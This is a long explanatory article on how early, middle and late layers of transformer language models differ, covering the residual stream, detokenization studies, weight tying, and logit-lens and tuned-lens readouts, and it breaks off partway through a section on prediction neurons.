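# Early, middle and late layers in transformers, and whether the middle is an information bottleneck

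## How a transformer's layers share one vector, and what the three-region view claims

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Most current large language models are "decoder-only" transformers, in which each position in the text can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. The network processes the text through a stack of layers. The smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. A model's layers all share the same design and differ only in their learned weights, so the design alone doesn't give layer 5 a different job from layer 25.

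Layers at different depths of a trained model behave differently. A common explanation is that the first layers have to work with vectors from a lookup table and the last layers have to produce vectors that one matrix can turn into a prediction, while the middle layers are less directly bound by either constraint. A stronger claim is that the middle layers also act as an information bottleneck, discarding whatever the output does not need. Both ideas depend on what passes from one layer to the next.

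### From token to prediction

Suppose the input is "The capital of France is". A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary, which has 50,257 entries in GPT-2. The model then looks up each token's row in the embedding, a learned table with one row of *d* numbers for each vocabulary entry. In the largest GPT-2, *d* is 1,600. GPT-2 adds to this row a second vector that depends only on the token's position. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) writes the sum as WE(w_i) + PE(i), word embedding plus position embedding. Many newer models leave position out of this sum and supply it inside the attention blocks.

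The result is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps at each token position and to which every layer adds its output. In the notation of *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), with h^ℓ for the stream after ℓ layers and F^ℓ for everything the next layer computes, the update is

$$h^{\ell+1} = h^{\ell} + F^{\ell}(h^{\ell})$$

Each layer adds to the stream without overwriting it, so after L layers the stream equals the embedding plus the sum of all L additions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the stream to a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps whatever one layer adds until a later layer adds the negative of it.

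Each layer has two blocks. One is the attention block, which contains several heads, the only parts of the network that move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a linear projection of the vector at each, and averages the projections using those weights. It then projects the result again and adds it to the current position's stream. In "The capital of France is", a head might copy information about "France" to the position of "is".

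The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called the feed-forward block, works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, applies a fixed nonlinear function to it, and adds the neuron's own output vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. In most models the MLP block works on the stream after attention has added to it, but in Pythia, a family of open research models, the two blocks run in parallel on the same input.

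Before each block, a normalisation step rescales a copy of the stream vector to a standard size and leaves the original unchanged. The block's output therefore depends on the vector's direction and hardly at all on how long it has grown.

After the last layer comes one more normalisation, and then the unembedding, a matrix W_U with one row of *d* numbers per vocabulary entry. The dot product of a token's row with the normalised vector is that token's logit, a raw score. The softmax function exponentiates all the logits and divides by their total, which gives probabilities:

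$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{L})\big)$$

The stream has few dimensions compared with the number of neurons that communicate through it. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer model, there are therefore 100 neurons in earlier layers for every dimension of the stream, and another 100 in later layers. They call such vectors "bottleneck activations". The term can be confusing because the stream has the same width at every depth. Its narrowness is not evidence that the middle layers in particular discard information.

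### What fixes the two ends

The first vector depends only on the token and, in some models, its position. "Bank" at position five starts from the same 1,600 numbers whether the text is about a river or a robbery. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, describes the stream at this point as encoding "little more than the identity of the current token".

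After the last layer, the vector must hold the answer in a specific format. For the model to predict "Paris", the row for "Paris" in the unembedding matrix must have a larger dot product with the final vector than the 50,256 other rows. If the vector holds the answer in some other form, no later layer can convert it, and no other position can use it because no attention block follows.

Elhage and colleagues show how embedding and unembedding differ by considering a transformer with no layers, which applies the unembedding (W_U) directly to the embedding (W_E) and so computes only W_U W_E. The best such a model can do is learn which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". The unembedding has to map a vector to the *next* token, so despite its name, it does not in general undo the embedding.

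Strictly, these constraints apply to one vector at each end. Extending them to whole regions takes a further argument, which nostalgebraist (2020) gives in *interpreting GPT*, a blog post on GPT-2. Because layers add to the stream, they can easily learn to leave it mostly unchanged. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over one big one. A format that holds at one end should therefore persist for some layers and change gradually, though the argument doesn't guarantee this. Even at the ends, the constraint may cover only part of the vector. Elhage and colleagues found that in models with a large *d*, the embedding and unembedding vectors concentrate in a small fraction of the available dimensions, and that they share only some of these.

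For the middle layers, ordinary training sets no target. The loss compares predictions with the actual text, and predictions exist only at the top. As *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) describes it, the output at position *k* learns to predict token *k*+1. But the absence of a target is not an absence of pressure. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, a 2016 study of the additive design in general, worked out how the training signal travels back. Writing 𝓛 for the loss and h for the vectors at all positions together,

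$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h^{\ell}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h^{L}} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h^{L}}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h^{\ell}}\sum_{i=\ell}^{L-1}F^{i}(h^{i})$$

The left-hand side is the gradient, which measures how a small change at layer ℓ would alter the loss. The standalone term on the right is the gradient at the final layer, which reaches every earlier layer undiminished. The product term passes through the intervening layers. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) used this result to argue that gradients do not vanish in deep networks. Here it means that the output directly influences the training of layer 10 to some extent, as well as that of the last layer.

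Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, point out that each token's vector has to help predict the output at its own position and also preserve information that other positions need. Attention blocks in higher layers read the middle vector, so the losses at later positions shape it too.

Training can give the middle layers a target. *LayerSkip* (2024) describes a training method that lets a model stop early and answer from an intermediate layer. It adds a loss at the lower layers so that the unembedding can turn their vectors into predictions. Applying that loss to all layers at every step slowed training and reduced the last layer's accuracy, so the method applies it to only some layers at a time. The drop in accuracy is some evidence that the model benefits when its middle layers' vectors don't have to be readable as predictions.

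### One matrix or two

GPT-2 uses the same matrix at both ends, so each token's starting vector is also the row that scores that token at the output. Such a model has "tied" weights. Tying saves parameters, which matters most in small models. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that the input and output matrices make up about 73% of the parameters in the 70-million-parameter Pythia and 9% in the 2.8-billion one. Most larger recent models don't tie their weights. Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 learn two separate matrices, while Qwen3 models are tied up to 4 billion parameters and untied from 8 billion.

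A matrix shared between embedding and unembedding ends up more like an unembedding matrix. Lopardo and colleagues compared two training runs of the open model OLMo-1B, one with a shared (tied) matrix and one with separate (untied) matrices. They fitted the best linear map between pairs of matrices and measured how closely each token's vectors then lined up, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The tied matrix scored 0.72 against the untied model's unembedding and 0.53 against its embedding. The two runs used different versions of the training data, which makes the comparison less reliable. However, GPT-Neo (tied) and Pythia (untied) showed the same pattern with a smaller gap, 0.64 to 0.51. The bias toward the unembedding seems to arise because gradients from the output side are much larger early in training. When the researchers scaled up the gradients from the input side, the bias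 shrank.

The early layers of a tied model thus start from vectors that training shaped mainly for the output, which does not make their work easier. Lopardo and colleagues trained a translator for each layer to convert its vectors into the model's final prediction. At the input, the translated prediction still differed from the final one by about 9.2 bits in the tied OLMo-1B, compared with 7.0 in the untied one. The gap between the two models narrowed with depth.

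Tying also changes what a measurement can show. An untied model has separate input and output formats for tokens, so a researcher can ask which one a given layer resembles. Because a tied model uses the same format for both, a researcher can only distinguish "like the input" from "like the output" by whether the vector points to the current token or the next. Much of the early evidence about layers comes from GPT-2, which is tied.

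### Where the view comes from

The habit of dividing transformers by depth began with BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in masked words and, unlike a decoder-only model, uses the text on both sides. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) froze BERT and trained probes on it. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal vectors. Across eight labelling tasks, parts of speech became recoverable at the shallowest depth, followed by phrase structure, then semantic roles and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Tenney and colleagues cautioned that a probe can miss a pattern that is there, and that a pattern it finds may play no part in what the model does.

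Voita and colleagues brought in the idea of a bottleneck the same year. They trained one architecture on the same data with different objectives and estimated how much each layer's vector revealed about its input token. In the masked-word model, this information fell through the lower layers and recovered in the top two, as one would expect if the vector moves away from the vocabulary in the middle layers and then returns to it. In the left-to-right language model, it kept falling while information about the next token rose. The difference makes sense, since a masked-word model mostly ends on the token it started from and a left-to-right model has to end on the next one. But the fall and recovery therefore came from an objective that decoder-only models do not use.

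The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to an intermediate layer as if it were the last. nostalgebraist expected early layers to look like the input and late layers like the output, with a gradual change in between. But in GPT-2, the resemblance to the input mostly disappeared after a single layer.

Starting in 2024, papers divided a model's depth into named stages. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed four, based partly on experiments that delete or swap layers. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) treats the middle layers as a group and compares them to painters on an assembly line, each adding to the same canvas. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, reason most directly from the roles of the first and last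 layers. They write that early layers mix context, late layers align with next-token prediction, and middle layers are "freed from these pressures". They put the boundaries at about 20% and 85% of relative depth, which is a layer's position as a percentage of the model's total. The claim that middle layers are freed is their hypothesis, and their experiments instead study the very large values that appear in the stream at those depths.

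### The view as predictions that could fail

The three-region view holds that early layers are tied to the embedding, late layers to the unembedding, and middle layers less constrained by either. Put so loosely it can survive almost any result. It becomes testable once it commits to something like the following:

- Early vectors resemble their tokens' embeddings, and the resemblance fades over several layers. If it is gone after one, as nostalgebraist's result suggests for GPT-2, the early region is one layer deep.
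- The unembedding gives sensible predictions from late layers and poor ones from the middle. If a middle layer already yields something close to the final prediction, the output's influence extends that far down.
- A change to one end mostly alters the layers near it. The comparison of tied and untied OLMo-1B fits, because the difference was largest in the early layers. A middle that shifted just as much would count against the view.
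- Different measurements place the boundaries at similar relative depths, and do so in different models. If every measurement has its own boundary, or changes smoothly with none, then "three regions" is only a convenient way of talking.

*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) gives a rival account with two phases, in which the pressure to build a full representation of the input competes with the pressure to resolve it into a prediction. On this account, the building-up peaks in the middle layers. Calling those layers "unconstrained" would be misleading, because that job is demanding.

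### Three meanings of "less constrained"

Much of the disagreement over the middle layers comes from confusing three properties. A vector may be in a format that the vocabulary matrices cannot decode, it may contain little information, or changing it may have little effect on the model's output. Each can be true without the others.

A vector can hold information in a format that the unembedding can't read. nostalgebraist notes that a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same function. The rotation would preserve all the information, but the unembedding would return nonsense. Real models do a milder version of this. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) attributes part of the logit lens's unreliability to "representational drift", in which the same feature takes a different form at different layers. Lad and colleagues trained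 probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. The probes were most accurate in the middle layers, where the logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions. Conversely, a vector that is just a multiple of the unembedding row for "Paris" is perfectly readable but holds almost nothing except "Paris".

The amount of information in a layer also doesn't determine how well the model tolerates changes to it. A layer that carried only a single bit, for whether the text is in French or English, would hold very little information, but flipping that bit would ruin the output. Information can also be present at many layers without the model depending on it equally at each. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed properties from BERT's vectors one layer at a time and measured the damage to word prediction. With unmasked input, probes could recover part of speech at every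 layer with over 80% accuracy, but removing it did the most harm at layer 11.

A vector can be in a format that the unembedding can't read and still tolerate little disturbance, for example if its code is rotated and the next layer works only with that exact rotation. A vector close to the output format can tolerate a moderate disturbance if the leading token's logit is far enough ahead to stay in front. Lad and colleagues report that swapping the last two layers wrecks the predictions of some models but leaves GPT-2's largely intact.

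The bottleneck claim is only about how much information the stream carries, so unreadable logit lens output cannot establish it, and neither can the finding that a layer can be deleted with little harm. Deleting a middle layer removes one addition to the stream and leaves everything the earlier layers added. If the model still performs well, the missing addition may have been redundant, or later layers may have compensated for it. In both cases, the stream could still carry nearly all the information about the input.

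## How the input embedding shapes the early layers

Many rows of the embedding table represent only a piece of a word. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Meta's Llama 2, whose tokeniser splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". It splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four. Neither word has its own row in the table, and the row for "astern" is shared by every word that contains that piece.

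Some rows are also poorly trained. *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) notes that a token's row gets a training signal from the input side only when the token occurs in the text. It estimates that in 200 billion training tokens, the rarest tokens in a sample of Wikipedia would appear about 1,660 times and the most common ones more than a billion times. Even well-trained rows for whole words can be misleading. For example, "social security" means something that neither "social" nor "security" means alone.

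The early layers therefore start from vectors that may contain little information about the word or phrase they belong to. Detokenization, a term from *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022), is the merging of a word's pieces into a vector for the whole word.

### Building a word from two pieces

The model in that 2022 paper split "Libertarian" into "Libert" and "arian". It has to merge them at "arian", because the position of "Libert" can't use information from later positions.

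When "Libertarian" is split into the tokens "Libert" and "arian", the residual stream at "arian" at first holds only that token's embedding. An attention head then adds a vector computed from "Libert". The meaning of "Libertarian" isn't the sum of its pieces, so the MLP block is also needed. Its nonlinear function can respond to the combination of the two vectors, and its output moves the stream toward a vector for the whole word.

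*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) reports signs of both steps in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 32 layers. The second piece of a two-piece word attended strongly to the first piece in the first two or three layers, and then this attention fell by up to 90%.

To study the MLP's role, they split words that the tokeniser normally keeps whole, such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing". They then looked for MLP outputs whose closest match in the embedding table was the whole word. Only about 5% of layers produced such an output for a given word, but deleting those outputs cut the share of words that became recognisable in the residual stream from 85% to 18%. Part of this drop follows from the method, because they used comparison with the embedding table both to choose which outputs to delete and to measure the result.

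A second test avoids this circularity. Kaplan and colleagues split the names of countries into pieces and asked Llama 2 for each country's capital. It got 88% right. Deleting random MLP outputs reduced this to 74%, and deleting the outputs that matched the country's name reduced it to 41%.

### Separating attention from the MLP

Busigin and Pinter (2026) designed an experiment in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* to tell the two steps apart. They also split words that Llama 2 normally stores as single tokens, so they could judge success against the vector the model computes for the intact word. Their score, "canonicity", is the cosine similarity between the stream at the last piece and the stream for the intact word, both taken at the second-to-last layer. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

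The model's next-token predictions are closer to those for the intact word when a split has higher canonicity. In the top fifth of splits by canonicity, the most likely next token matched the intact word's 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the bottom fifth. Llama 2 predicted much the same continuations for "advanced" when Busigin and Pinter split it into "ad" and "vanced" as when they left it intact. After "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began a new word such as "draft" or "diet".

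They then paired successful splits with failed ones and used activation patching, which copies one component's output from one run into another to see what changes. They built two sets of pairs, each with more than 6,000:

- **Same last piece.** "Po" + "or" succeeds (0.91) and "err" + "or" fails (0.48). The last position starts from the same embedding in both, so the difference must arrive through attention. Copying the attention output of layer 1 from the first run into the second moved the result 53% of the way toward the vector for "poor".
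- **Same first piece.** "Folder" succeeds and "food" fails when both start with the piece "fo". Attention brings nearly the same signal from "fo" in both runs, and copying it closed only 1% of the gap. Copying the layer 1 MLP output closed 53%.

Busigin and Pinter count layers from zero, so layer 1 is the second layer. Patching attention there closed only 6.2% of the gap in ordinary sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure.

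The signal from attention is weak by itself. Three heads contribute most of it, and their outputs have an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the embedding of the whole word. The MLP combines this signal with the local embedding to produce a vector much closer to that of the intact word.

How the MLP does so is less clear. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving words from an "inner lexicon". Busigin and Pinter reject any account in which the MLP looks up discrete entries, because canonicity rose smoothly as they scaled the MLP's output from zero to its normal strength. But adding half of a retrieved vector would also have a partial effect, so this result does not rule out lookup. Scaling the MLP's input would be a better test. Kaplan and colleagues also call their lexicon "soft" and allow several vectors to combine into one word, which narrows the disagreement.

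Layer 1 also accounts for only part of the canonicity. Removing its MLP output lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, and removing layer 0's lowered it by a similar amount.

### Longer words and other models

Words split into more pieces need more layers. Busigin and Pinter copied the whole residual stream at a word's last piece, one layer at a time, and recorded the layer at which this closed 80% of the gap. Two-piece words reached that point by layer 2, three-piece words by layer 5 and six-piece words by layer 6.

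The pieces in between seem to pass information about the first piece along the word in steps. Replacing the vectors at these positions with ones from a failed word lowered canonicity at the last piece by up to 9% for three-piece words and 21% for five-piece words. Each position mattered only during a window of two or three layers, and the window moved about one layer deeper with each successive position.

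Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in all twelve models they tested, but at different depths. The six models with rotary position encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens, needed one to three layers for words split into two tokens. Five older models, including two sizes of GPT-2, add learned position vectors to the embedding instead and needed five to ten layers. Differences in model size, tokeniser and training data did not match this difference in depth. Busigin and Pinter suggest that relative encoding makes it easier for a head to pick out the previous token, but they have not tested this.

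The early stream also predicts whether assembly will succeed. A probe scored held-out words by how far they lay along the direction from the average layer 2 vector of failed splits to that of successful ones. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is chance), was 0.94 for words on their own and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. A direction fitted on isolated words still reached 0.91 on new words in sentences. These scores come from the best and worst fifths of the splits, which are easier to tell apart than typical cases.

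The method needs a single-token version of each word, so it can't cover words like "northeastern" that the tokenizer always splits. To test such words, Kaplan and colleagues took the vector at the last piece, put it into a new prompt as if it were a single token, and asked Llama 2 to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model repeated up to 64% of the words. It failed on 23% of them whichever layer the vector came from, so some words may never get a single vector that represents the whole word.

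### Reading the first layer from its weights

The possible inputs to a transformer's first layer all come from its embedding tables, whereas researchers have to run the model to know what vectors a head in a later layer will receive. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) used this in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* to study the first attention layer of the 12-layer GPT-2 without running the model on any text.

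GPT-2's input at position *i* is a token vector e_i plus a position vector p_i. A head scores an earlier position *j* by passing both inputs through a learned matrix, which can be written as a single matrix W. Leaving out normalisation and terms that involve only position *j*, the score expands to

$$(e_i+p_i)\,W\,(e_j+p_j)^\top = e_iWe_j^\top + p_iWp_j^\top + p_iWe_j^\top + e_iWp_j^\top$$

The first term depends only on the two tokens, so anyone can compute it for every pair in the vocabulary. GPT-2 splits "Libertarian" into "Liber" and "tarian". When "tarian" is the current token, head 4 gives "Liber" the highest score of all 50,257 tokens. For "Jackson", the top tokens in head 7 include "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

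Kamoda and colleagues then checked these scores against how often pairs of tokens occur together in web text. Head 7 scored highest, with an average AUROC of 0.88. Some heads scored below 0.5. Head 1, for example, mostly matches a token with earlier copies of itself, which doesn't help combine tokens into words. The terms that depend on position favour nearby tokens, so together the weights direct attention to tokens that are close and likely to belong to the same word.

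This is good evidence that training fitted the first attention layer to the embedding table. It shows where attention goes, but not whether the information it fetches has much effect. In the two larger GPT-2 models that Busigin and Pinter patched, copying the last piece's entire stream after two layers closed only 2.3% of the gap. If the 12-layer model behaves similarly, its first layer starts assembling the word and later layers do most of the assembly. The weights also don't explain how GPT-2 suppresses this kind of attention for words that are already whole.

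### What the neuron studies found

The first evidence for detokenization came from Elhage, Hume and colleagues, who found individual neurons in early layers that fired on the last token of multi-token words, famous names, compound words and LaTeX commands.

A year later, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) searched more systematically in seven Pythia models. It used sparse probes, classifiers limited to a few neurons, to look for over 100 features of text. Many early neurons responded to a compound word such as "social security" but also to a large number of unrelated phrases. No single neuron identified the compound word reliably, but the summed activity of three neurons separated it almost perfectly from everything else, because each responded to different unrelated phrases.

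Gurnee and colleagues argue that phrases suit this shared coding because only one two-token phrase can end at a given position, so the code never has to represent two at once. They also found large input weights and strongly negative biases in roughly the first quarter of the MLP blocks, as their model of shared coding predicts.

The middle layers appeared to contain dedicated context neurons, which were active throughout a particular kind of text, such as French or Go code. Switching off the French neuron raised the prediction loss on French by 8% in the smallest model and 0.2% in the largest, but barely changed it on other text. Gurnee and colleagues warn that they could not prove these neurons respond to only one thing, because a rare second trigger is hard to find in billions of tokens.

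The compound-word result was a correlation, but later deletions and patches in Llama 2 showed that early MLP outputs affect the model's predictions. Later studies also identified a specific role for attention. A neuron can respond to "social security" only after an attention head has moved information about "social" to the position of "security", so finding the neuron explains only part of the process.

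### Is it the embedding or the missing context?

This activity near the input fits the three-region view, but it has two possible explanations. The early layers might depend on the embedding's format, or they might be doing work that has to come first whatever format the embedding uses.

The format of the input embedding seems to matter for only a layer or so. In Llama 2, the attention block in layer 0 could read the raw embedding of the first piece, but patching that block had no effect. The transfer began in layer 1, after layer 0 had changed the vectors. Beyond that, the depth at which the model assembles the pieces varies with the number of pieces and with how the model encodes position. Neither should matter so much if closeness to the embedding table were the main influence.

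Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. They built Engram, a module that uses the last two or three tokens to look up a stored vector and adds it to the stream if it suits the context. This gives the model something like a ready-made embedding for a short phrase. They motivate the design with an example from an earlier study, "Diana, Princess of Wales". In that study, the vector at "Wales" decoded as a country in layers 1 to 3, as a royal title in layers 4 and 5, and as Diana only in layer 6.

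Two 30-layer models were trained on the same data with the same total number of parameters, one with Engram in layers 2 and 15 and one without. Their layers were compared using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same inputs. Layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled about layer 12 of the other model. The Engram model's logit lens predictions also approached its final answer in earlier layers. In a smaller model with one Engram module, layer 2 was the best place for it, and the benefit shrank as the module moved deeper.

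The phrase lookup moved the early layers forward by seven layers, which suggests that much of their usual work is assembling local context. This shift would not be expected if they were simply staying close to the embedding. The seven-layer figure probably overstates the effect for ordinary text, because the comparison used the last tokens of named entities, where a phrase lookup helps most.

The input embedding still shapes the early layers, but mostly through what it leaves out. Embeddings also no longer have to enter only at the first layer. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram layers in blocks 2 and 15, and *FactorEngram* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3n supplies token-specific vectors at several depths. In such models, the middle layers also get input from a token table.

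### How fast the token's own embedding fades

The three-region view also predicts that each vector's resemblance to its token's embedding fades over the early layers. The obvious test is to plot the cosine similarity between the two at every depth, but researchers do not seem to have published such a curve for a current model. It would need careful reading anyway. Write e for the embedding and S for everything the layers have added so far. If S is perpendicular to e, then

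$$\cos(e+S,\;e) = \frac{\lVert e\rVert}{\lVert e+S\rVert}$$

Once the stream is ten times as long as the embedding, the similarity is 0.1, even though the embedding is still there in full.

The closest measurement comes from *OrthoRank* (2025), which compared each token's normalised vectors across the layers of Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. Vectors from neighbouring layers were similar, and the similarity fell steadily as the distance between layers increased. The comparison started from an early layer rather than the embedding, so it would miss a sharp initial change like the one nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2.

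Feucht and colleagues tested instead whether a linear probe could identify the current token from the residual stream. In Llama 2 and Llama 3, at the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", or of a word split into several tokens, the probe's accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, both for that token and for the ones before it. Other tokens did not show this drop. The pattern fits detokenization, in which a vector for the whole name or word replaces the vectors for its pieces. As with any probe, failure to recover information doesn't prove that it is gone.

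Jaiswal and colleagues argue that token identity gets lost. In a 1-billion-parameter model, they swapped similar tokens such as "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen" in otherwise identical sentences and found that the two tokens' vectors stayed very close until the last few layers. But they measured plain distance without correcting for vector length, which usually grows with depth, so small distances in early layers are hard to interpret. The late separation also counts against a loss of identity. The preceding text is the same in both sentences, so the difference can only have come from the swapped token's own residual stream, which must have carried it through the earlier layers.

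Adding token-specific vectors at every layer improved the models' predictions for both rare and common tokens. The improvement may come from giving the middle layers a fresh copy of the token's identity, or from the added parameters.

The residual stream can become easier to match to the input embedding table after the first few layers, which is evidence against a steady fade with depth. Kaplan and colleagues split single-token words into pieces in Llama 2 and compared the stream at the last piece with the rows of the input table. The whole word's row was the closest match for more than 80% of words around layer 15 of 32, and the share declined after that. Llama 2 has separate input and output matrices, so this is not a resemblance to the output format. The closest row may still be a poor match, though, and the words were artificially split.

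## How the output unembedding shapes the late layers

If the output shapes a whole region of late layers, and not just the final vector, then applying the unembedding to intermediate vectors should start to give usable token predictions some layers before the end.

### Reading an intermediate layer as a prediction

The logit lens checks this by taking the stream after layer ℓ and applying the model's own last step to it:

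$$q^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{\ell})\big)$$

The result is the prediction the model would make if every later layer added nothing.

A model with three output tokens and a three-dimensional residual stream can be worked through by hand. In this example, the prompt is "The capital of France is", and the rows of W_U are (2, 2, 0) for "Paris", (2, −2, 0) for "London" and (−2, 0, 0) for "the". The first coordinate separates the cities from "the", the second separates the two cities from each other, and the third doesn't affect any logit. For simplicity, normalisation only divides a vector by its length.

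| Layer | Stream | Normalised | "Paris" | "London" | "the" | KL to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (−3, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) | 2% | 2% | 96% | 5.4 bits |
| Middle | (6, 0, 8) | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 48% | 48% | 4% | 0.8 bits |
| Late (the last) | (12, 16, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 94% | 4% | 2% | 0 bits |

In the last row, the logit for "Paris" is 2 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.8. The logits for "London" and "the" are −0.4 and −1.2, and the softmax turns the three logits into probabilities of 94%, 4% and 2%.

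The final column is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With p for the model's final distribution and v running over the vocabulary,

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q^{\ell}) = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\log_2 \frac{p(v)}{q^{\ell}(v)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions match, and large when the intermediate layer gives very little probability to tokens that the final layer favours.

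In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that this divergence fell fairly smoothly after the first layer. By the middle of the network, the model's eventual top guess was usually among the leading candidates. For the words "GPT-3, an", earlier layers predicted "enormous" and "massive", which are wrong but make sense as descriptions of GPT-3. But in a passage that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" became the top guess only in the very last layers, although the model could have copied it from the earlier text. So in GPT-2 the output format extends well into the middle layers, further than the three-region view would suggest, but the model doesn't always reach its final prediction by then.

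### Two causes of a bad readout

At the middle layer of the worked example, the lens assigns 48% each to "Paris" and "London". Attention may not have brought over anything about France yet, in which case the 8 in the third coordinate stands for something unrelated. Alternatively, the 8 may already mean "France", and a prompt about Britain would have produced −8. A later layer would then move this value to the second coordinate, where it can affect the logits. The lens gives the same probabilities in both cases.

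Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, try to separate the two cases by fitting a translator for each layer. The translator is an affine map, meaning a matrix A followed by the addition of a constant vector b:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_{\ell}(h^{\ell}) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_{\ell}h^{\ell} + b_{\ell})$$

They freeze the model, including its unembedding, and train A and b on a large sample of text to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's. The vector b accounts for the later layers' additions, whose average is not zero, although the logit lens in effect assumes it is. The matrix A allows for a change of coordinates. In the example, a matrix that moves the third coordinate into the second turns (6, 0, 8) into (6, 8, 0), and the readout becomes 94% "Paris". If the third coordinate were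 the same for prompts about France and Britain, no translator could break the tie.

The difference was large in some models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, the logit lens produced no sensible predictions before layer 21 on a sample passage, whereas the tuned lens produced them earlier. The logit lens also systematically favoured certain tokens. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over many texts and found that, at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the result differed from the average final prediction by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the average final predictions of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differ by only 0.0068 bits.

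In BLOOM and the 125-million-parameter OPT, the logit lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. The abrupt loss of resemblance to the input that nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2 therefore does not occur in all transformers.

A better readout from the tuned lens doesn't prove that the model had already made its prediction by that layer, because the translator can make predictions itself. Given only the embedding of "Barack", it could learn to output "Obama" before any layer had run, just as a transformer with no layers can. Training the translator to match the model's output instead of the actual next token removes the incentive to learn things the model never learned, but the translator can still learn a step that the model takes only in later layers. The lens can also miss a prediction that is already present, because an affine map can't extract one that requires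 a nonlinear step.

Belrose and colleagues therefore tested whether the lens relies on the same directions in the stream as the model does. At layer 18 of the 410-million-parameter Pythia, they searched for the directions whose removal changed the lens's output the most. They then removed each direction from the stream itself and ran the model's remaining layers. The effects on the lens's output and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

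A second test, in the 160-million-parameter Pythia, compared how the lens and the model respond to the same change. It replaced the values along the ten most influential directions with values from another text, then compared the resulting shift in the lens's readout with the shift in the model's output. The shifts agreed more closely in later layers, as one would expect if late vectors are close to the output format. A change there passes through few remaining layers, so it changes the prediction fairly directly.

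The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, handles the change of coordinates by using the average linear effect of a layer's activations on later outputs instead of a fitted translator.

### Prediction neurons and suppression neurons

Lad and colleagues applied the logit lens to 16 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 12 and 48 layers. The entropy of the readout, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the vocabulary, stayed high through the early and middle layers. From around the midpoint, both the entropy and the KL divergence to the final output fell steadily. (One sentence of their paper calls the divergence "low" before the midpoint, which is hard to square with a later fall.)

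Models differ in how they follow this trend. *Steering off Course* (2025) examined a method that looks for factual answers by contrasting token probabilities at different layers, and found that the patterns the method depends on vary between models.

To explain the fall, Lad and colleagues looked at individual MLP neurons. If a neuron has output vector w and activation a, its direct effect on the logits, leaving out the final normalisation, is

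$$\Delta\,\text{logits} = a\,W_U w$$

which is one number per vocabulary token. In the three-token model, a neuron with w = (0, 1, 0) and an activation of 1 raises the logit of "Paris" by 2, lowers that of "London" by 2 and leaves "the" alone.

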